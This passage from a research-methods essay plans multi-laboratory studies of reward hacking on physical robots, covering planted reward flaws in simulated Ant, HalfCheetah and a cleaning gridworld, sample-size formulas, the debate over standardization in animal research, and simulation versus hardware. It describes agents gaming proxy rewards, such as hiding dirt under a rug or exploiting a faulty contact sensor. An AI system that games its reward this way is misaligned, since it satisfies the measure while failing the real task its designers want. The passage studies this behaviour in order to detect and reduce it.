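Bora also tested how often the robot fell when pushed. All the simulated robots started together and were pushed after the same delay, so the push hit them at the same point in their stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88 percent of them, while a push of 2 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50 percent. These figures were misleading, and testing more robots would have made them more precise without correcting them. When Bora randomized the timing, falls while walking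 rose steadily with the strength of the push, from 3 to 47 percent. A laboratory that always starts its robot in the same pose and disturbs it after the same delay could make the same mistake on hardware.

People who score behaviour need similar precautions. In *Laboratory conditions matter* (Mallien, Munk and colleagues, 2026), four laboratories scored the nests of mice that lived alone or in groups. Staff at one site saw little difference between single and grouped females. An expert who didn't know how the mice had lived then scored photographs from every site, and found that the grouped females at that site built clearly more complex nests. In a robot study, the same few people should score video from all the laboratories without knowing which reward each robot received.

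Averaging the time to find an exploit is misleading because many runs end without finding one. If 3 of 29 runs find it after 30, 50 and 70 minutes, the average is 50 minutes, even though the other 26 runs had not found it after 80. Survival analysis accounts for these unfinished runs, as it does for animals still alive at the end of a biological study.

Breakages are too rare to be the only measure of harm. At the ROBEL laboratories' rate of about two broken motors per thousand hours, the expected number of breakages in a study with 39 hours of training is 0.08. Falls, overloaded motors and worn feet are common enough to compare. Laboratories should report them per hour and alongside the true return, because a robot may fall rarely only because it has learned to stand still.

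### Planted flaws and accidental exploits

If researchers plant a flaw, they know exactly when an agent is exploiting it, whereas if they wait for an exploit to appear by accident, they do not know beforehand what to look for or whether there is anything to find. Two simulation studies from 2026 illustrate how to plant such flaws.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds faults to three standard simulated robots. In its version of the Ant, the benchmark on which the Open Ant is based, a motion sensor fails under hard impacts. If the total contact force exceeds 400 and the forward speed exceeds 3.5, the agent earns a bonus of ten times the contact force, which is more than 4,000 points in a single step. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the bonus starts when the front of the body drops low enough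 at high speed to confuse a ground-facing sensor. The third robot, an arm, earns 50 points if its tip stays in a small hidden region for 15 steps.

Random movements rarely trigger these faults, so an agent can learn something about the real task before it discovers the bonus. Opryshko and colleagues trained each method ten times and recorded both returns. They also trained agents on the true reward as a control.

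On the Ant, the ordinary learner ended with a lower true return than the control. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing hard impacts made its learning unstable. If so, the flaw lowered performance even though the agent never learned to exploit it reliably. To distinguish such instability from reliable exploitation, a laboratory should count how often the agent triggers the flaw. Averages over ten runs don't show how many found the exploit, so a shared study should publish the results of every run.

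One of Opryshko and colleagues' grid environments has an especially useful control. An agent has to push a box upwards but can earn 5 spurious points by stepping on a cell at the bottom. In a second version, the same bonus is at the top, where collecting it does not interfere with the task. A safeguard that blocks the bonus in both versions is reacting to any unfamiliar reward, not specifically to reward hacking. Their safeguard accepted the harmless bonus.

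The other study, *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), places a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy is the number of cells that look clean, and the true objective is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

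Before training anything, Osei wrote two simple policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true objective, while the one that delivered it scored 23.9 and 3.6. A laboratory could run the same check on a robot in an afternoon to confirm that a planted flaw can be exploited.

The agent that Osei then trained on the proxy alone scored 23 on the proxy and made no deliveries. A corrected agent, penalized for covering dirt or still carrying it at the end, also scored 23 but made two deliveries. Switching from the corrected policy to the uncorrected one leaves the proxy unchanged, so the switch does not meet Skalse and colleagues' condition that the proxy must rise. The uncorrected policy is still a clear case of specification gaming, so the study needs a list of exploits as well as the two returns.

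With such a simple flaw, Osei can account for every piece of dirt. If *proxy* is the number of cells that became clean-looking, *true* the number of deliveries, and *cost* the number of pieces covered or still carried at the end, then

proxy = true + cost.

For the corrected agent, this gives 3 = 2 + 1. It covered nothing, so it must have been carrying one piece at the end, although Osei describes it as entirely free of abandoned dirt. The uncorrected agent's numbers are also inconsistent. Twenty cells count as clean at the start, so a final score of 23 means three changed, but Osei's accounting lists only two. These discrepancies are small, but other researchers can find them only if a study publishes its raw counts.

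Osei reports one layout and one trained agent of each kind, which is too little to estimate how often training produces the exploit. How much the penalty helped is also unclear, because the corrected agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned partly from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new data overwrote the demonstrations during training, and deliveries fell back towards the level of the uncorrected agent.

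Neither flaw would transfer directly to a physical robot. The Ant's flaw rewards hard impacts, which could break the robot's legs. A safer flaw for the Open Ant might add 1 centimetre of false progress per step whenever one knee has stayed within a narrow range of angles for 15 steps. Walking at 3 centimetres per second earns 0.36 per step, so standing still with the knee in that range would earn almost three times as much. The policy has to be able to observe the trigger. A hidden spot on the floor would be a poor choice because the Open Ant's policy does not receive the robot's position.

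Laboratories should adjust the range of angles in a pilot study until the exploit appears in about half the runs. If it appeared in every run or in none, laboratories could not tell whether a change in conditions made it more or less common.

Researchers cannot use a flaw they planted to estimate how often ordinary rewards contain flaws. The control runs can help because they use an ordinary reward and the same separate measurement of the true objective, so researchers may find exploits that nobody planned.

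Planted flaws are also good for comparing remedies. Opryshko and colleagues' safeguard predicts how learning from a surprising experience would change the policy, and discards the experience if the change looks bad by the agent's current estimates. It performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven of their tasks. But a much simpler method, which learned a model of the reward from early data and then stopped updating it, did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven. A shared study should include simple remedies like this one, or it may overstate the benefit of a complicated method.

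### How many runs and how many robots

If each run independently has probability p of finding an exploit, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To make this chance at least 95 percent, n must be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.1 this is 28.4, so a laboratory needs 29 runs. At 80 minutes each, the length of the Open Ant trials, they take about 39 robot-hours. If the exploit appears in none of the 29, the laboratory can be fairly confident that it would appear in fewer than about 10 percent of runs.

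Measuring how common an exploit is takes many more runs. If 3 of 29 runs find it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Distinguishing 10 percent from 40 percent takes 29 runs per group. Distinguishing 10 percent from 20 percent takes 196, or about 261 robot-hours per group, which is probably too many for one laboratory with one robot.

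These formulas assume that the runs are independent. Runs on the same robot share its worn motors, its camera calibration and usually its floor, so they tend to turn out alike. With k robots, m runs on each, and a correlation of ρ between runs on the same robot, the runs carry as much information about the average share as

km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For four robots with five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/3, or about 7. More runs on the same four robots would help very little, because the figure can never exceed k/ρ = 8.

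The chance of seeing an exploit at all depends on exactly how robots differ. A common model, the beta-binomial, gives each robot its own probability of finding the exploit. With an average of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.5, the chance that five runs on one robot all miss it is

(0.9/1) × (1.9/2) × (2.9/3) × (3.9/4) × (4.9/5) ≈ 0.79.

All four robots miss it with probability 0.79⁴ ≈ 0.39. The table compares three ways to divide 20 runs under this model.

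| Robots | Runs per robot | Equivalent independent runs | Chance of seeing the exploit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.9 | 31 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.7 | 61 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 88 |

The study would need 13 robots to reach 95 percent with five runs per robot. Thirteen laboratories with one robot each could finish in a day, since five runs take less than seven hours. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a pilot study would have to estimate it. If it were 0.1, seven robots would be enough.

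### The standardization debate in animal research

Adding laboratories raises the question of how alike they should be. Biologists have debated this since 1999, when Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek tested the same strains of mice in three laboratories at the same time (*Genetics of mouse behavior*). They used six behavioural tests and matched the equipment, procedures and many features of the surroundings. The strains differed markedly in every test, but behaviour also differed systematically between laboratories. In some tests, the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory.

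This last result is the most worrying for a robot study. If a flawed reward leads to exploits in one laboratory but not in another, the laboratories will disagree about whether the reward is a problem, however carefully each one works. A uniform difference in speed matters less, because a laboratory whose robots all walk 10 percent more slowly than those elsewhere can still compare rewards fairly.

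In 2009 Helene Richter, Joseph Garner and Hanno Würbel argued that strict standardization was a cause of poor reproducibility. Laboratories always differ in uncontrolled ways, such as noise, smells and staff, so a laboratory that keeps its own conditions as uniform as possible gets a precise answer that may hold only there. Würbel told The Scientist that nobody would run a clinical trial only on healthy white 18-year-old men from one place. The three researchers proposed heterogenization, which means deliberately varying conditions within each study. BioEd Online reported that, in their reanalysis of existing mouse data, standardized comparisons produced about ten times as many spurious results as varied ones.

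Richter's group then varied the conditions in four new experiments and reported almost perfect reproducibility. Other biologists objected that the group had treated 36 measures of behaviour as independent when many were closely related. For example, a mouse at the edge of an arena cannot also be in the centre. When the critics allowed for these relationships, they detected no benefit from varying the conditions. Robot researchers could make the same mistake by counting speed, distance and return as three separate confirmations of one result.

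A larger test also gave heterogenization little support. In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (Richter, Garner and colleagues, 2011), six laboratories compared two mouse strains. Each laboratory ran one standardized experiment and another in which the age of the mice and the objects in their cages varied. The variation tended to improve reproducibility, but too weakly to make up for the large differences between laboratories.

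The evidence for using several laboratories is stronger. *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* (Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues, 2018) used data from 440 published animal studies to simulate experiments in one laboratory and in several. In the main example, 50 studies had tested whether cooling reduces brain damage after a stroke. The average reduction was 48 percent, which Voelkl and colleagues treated as the true effect. They simulated experiments with 24 animals, taken from one study or divided among several, and checked how often the 95 percent confidence interval included 48 percent.

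| Laboratories | Intervals containing the true effect (%) | Experiments that missed the effect (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 18 |
| 2 | 73 | 14 |
| 3 | 83 | 13 |
| 4 | 87 | 13 |

Larger samples from one laboratory made its intervals less likely to contain the true effect. A robot example shows how this can happen. Suppose an exploit appears in 30 percent of runs on average, and the share varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 40 runs, one laboratory's interval extends about 14 points either way and contains the overall average about 75 percent of the time. With 400 runs, it extends only 4.5 points and contains the average about 34 percent of the time, because the interval narrows around the laboratory's own share, which differs from the overall average.

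Voelkl and colleagues' figures probably overstate what a robot study would gain from using several laboratories. The published experiments used different animals and procedures, so they differed more than laboratories with the same robot and instructions would. Dividing a very small experiment can also make it more likely to miss an effect. With 12 animals in total, the miss rate rose from 30 percent with one laboratory to 36 percent with three.

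Later work suggests that the choice of which conditions to vary matters a lot. In *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* (Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues, 2023), one experimenter tested mice from six breeding sites in six laboratories with the same equipment. The laboratory explained 11.2 percent of the variation and the breeding site only 4.0 percent. Mixing mice from different sites therefore did little to make results agree across laboratories. KlaskTron's developers had likewise randomized the wrong properties.

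Some evidence also favours shared procedures. In *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*, Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues (2025) repeated three insect experiments in three laboratories with common instructions. They reproduced the statistical result in 83 percent of cases and the size of the effect in 66 percent. These rates are respectable, though each effect had already appeared in an earlier experiment. Mallien and colleagues (2026) had less success with mice. They sent littermates to four laboratories and matched the daily routine and the tests, but differences between sites still outweighed the effect of living alone or in a group. Only one site found wounds on its grouped males, in 55 percent of them.

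Agreeing on procedures is also hard. *A systematic assessment of preclinical multilaboratory studies* (2023) found that five of 16 such studies discussed their difficulties, and all five named the need to establish a consistent protocol. The three laboratories that tested drugs on worms needed nearly two years to establish theirs. In the same review, single-laboratory studies of similar treatments reported larger effects than multilaboratory studies in 10 of 14 comparisons, and the median ratio of single-laboratory to multilaboratory effect sizes was 4.18. Some of this gap could come from weaker methods or from journals' preference for striking results, so it does not measure the effect of local conditions alone.

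### What to fix and what to vary on robots

The animal evidence supports fixing the procedure and varying the surroundings. *Assessing the effects of fluids and antibiotics in an acute murine model* is the plan for a current study of sepsis in several laboratories. They all get their mice from the same source and use the same supplies, devices and written procedures, but their buildings and staff differ.

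In a robot study, every laboratory should use the same reward code, planted flaw, learning algorithm, run length and scoring rules, because a change to any of these would change the research question. Laboratories should deliberately vary the robots, floors and lighting, because these can affect whether an exploit works and will differ for other users of the robot. They can just record the remaining conditions, such as room temperature, repairs and the age of each motor.

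A laboratory with two Open Ants could run each robot once on a smooth floor and once on carpet at each of two light levels. This would take eight runs, or just under 11 robot-hours. Ten such laboratories would produce 80 runs on 20 robots, whose parts would cost about $44,000 in total. Control runs with the corrected reward would double the robot time but require no more robots.

Each laboratory tests every combination of floor and light, so researchers can separate the effects of the two. They could not do this if one laboratory had only carpet and dim light and another had only a smooth floor and bright light. Varying many more conditions would leave too few runs for each combination, as happened in the simulated experiments with 12 animals.

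Twenty Open Ants would still be 20 copies of one design, so the best second platform would have a different body but a similar reward. CyberRunner fits, because its reward is also based on progress that a camera measures. The planted flaw could be nearly the same on both machines. Open Ant would be credited with false progress for holding a knee at a certain angle, and CyberRunner for holding its board at a certain tilt. An exploit that appeared on both could not depend on legs or on a marble, although it might still depend on camera tracking. Using the same learning algorithm on both would prevent researchers from mistaking a difference between algorithms for a difference between robots.

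CyberRunner would contribute almost nothing on harm, for which the more fragile Physical Ant Lite would be a better companion.

### Doing the whole study in simulation

A laboratory could avoid most of this expense by using simulation instead of building a robot. Opryshko and colleagues' ordinary learner completed a million steps on the simulated Ant in 68 minutes, using an eighth of one H100 graphics card. The Open Ant takes 80 minutes to complete 40,000 steps, so a million would take about 33 hours. Twenty-nine runs of a million steps would take about 967 robot-hours, compared with about 33 hours in simulation on the same share of the card.

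Bora trained the humanoid in simulation on a single laptop. Running 2,048 copies at once gave it roughly 154 days of experience, with no repair costs from falls. At that expense, a laboratory could easily afford the 196 runs per group needed to distinguish a 10 percent rate from a 20 percent rate.

Simulation also makes the measurements easier. The simulator gives the robot's exact position, so researchers can measure the true objective without a second camera. They can change one condition and keep everything else identical, and another laboratory can repeat a run exactly if it uses the same software, hardware and random numbers. These are strong reasons to prefer a simulator for studying a flaw that exists entirely in the reward code.

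Exact repetition is less valuable when the simulator is wrong. Every laboratory that used the Open Ant's early simulator could have reproduced its jittering exploit exactly. Simulating more robots does not remove such errors either, as Bora's push test illustrates.

Simulated sensor faults can be inaccurate too. Opryshko and colleagues modelled theirs on problems in real walking robots, but they had to choose the force and speed at which the sensor fails. A real sensor might fail at other values, or in a way an agent could not exploit. A simulator is also unlikely to contain anything like Layzell's radio signals. It can also predict harm poorly, as Bohlinger and colleagues found when they counted their four-legged robot's falls.

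The most efficient plan is for the laboratories to run simulations first and publish a prediction before they train any robots. If 40 percent of simulated runs find the planted flaw, 29 independent runs on hardware would reliably reveal a difference of about 25 percentage points. Close agreement between simulation and hardware would justify studying similar software flaws mostly in simulation later. That would free the robots for research on cameras, markers and human scoring, where it is much harder to know in advance what a simulator should include.
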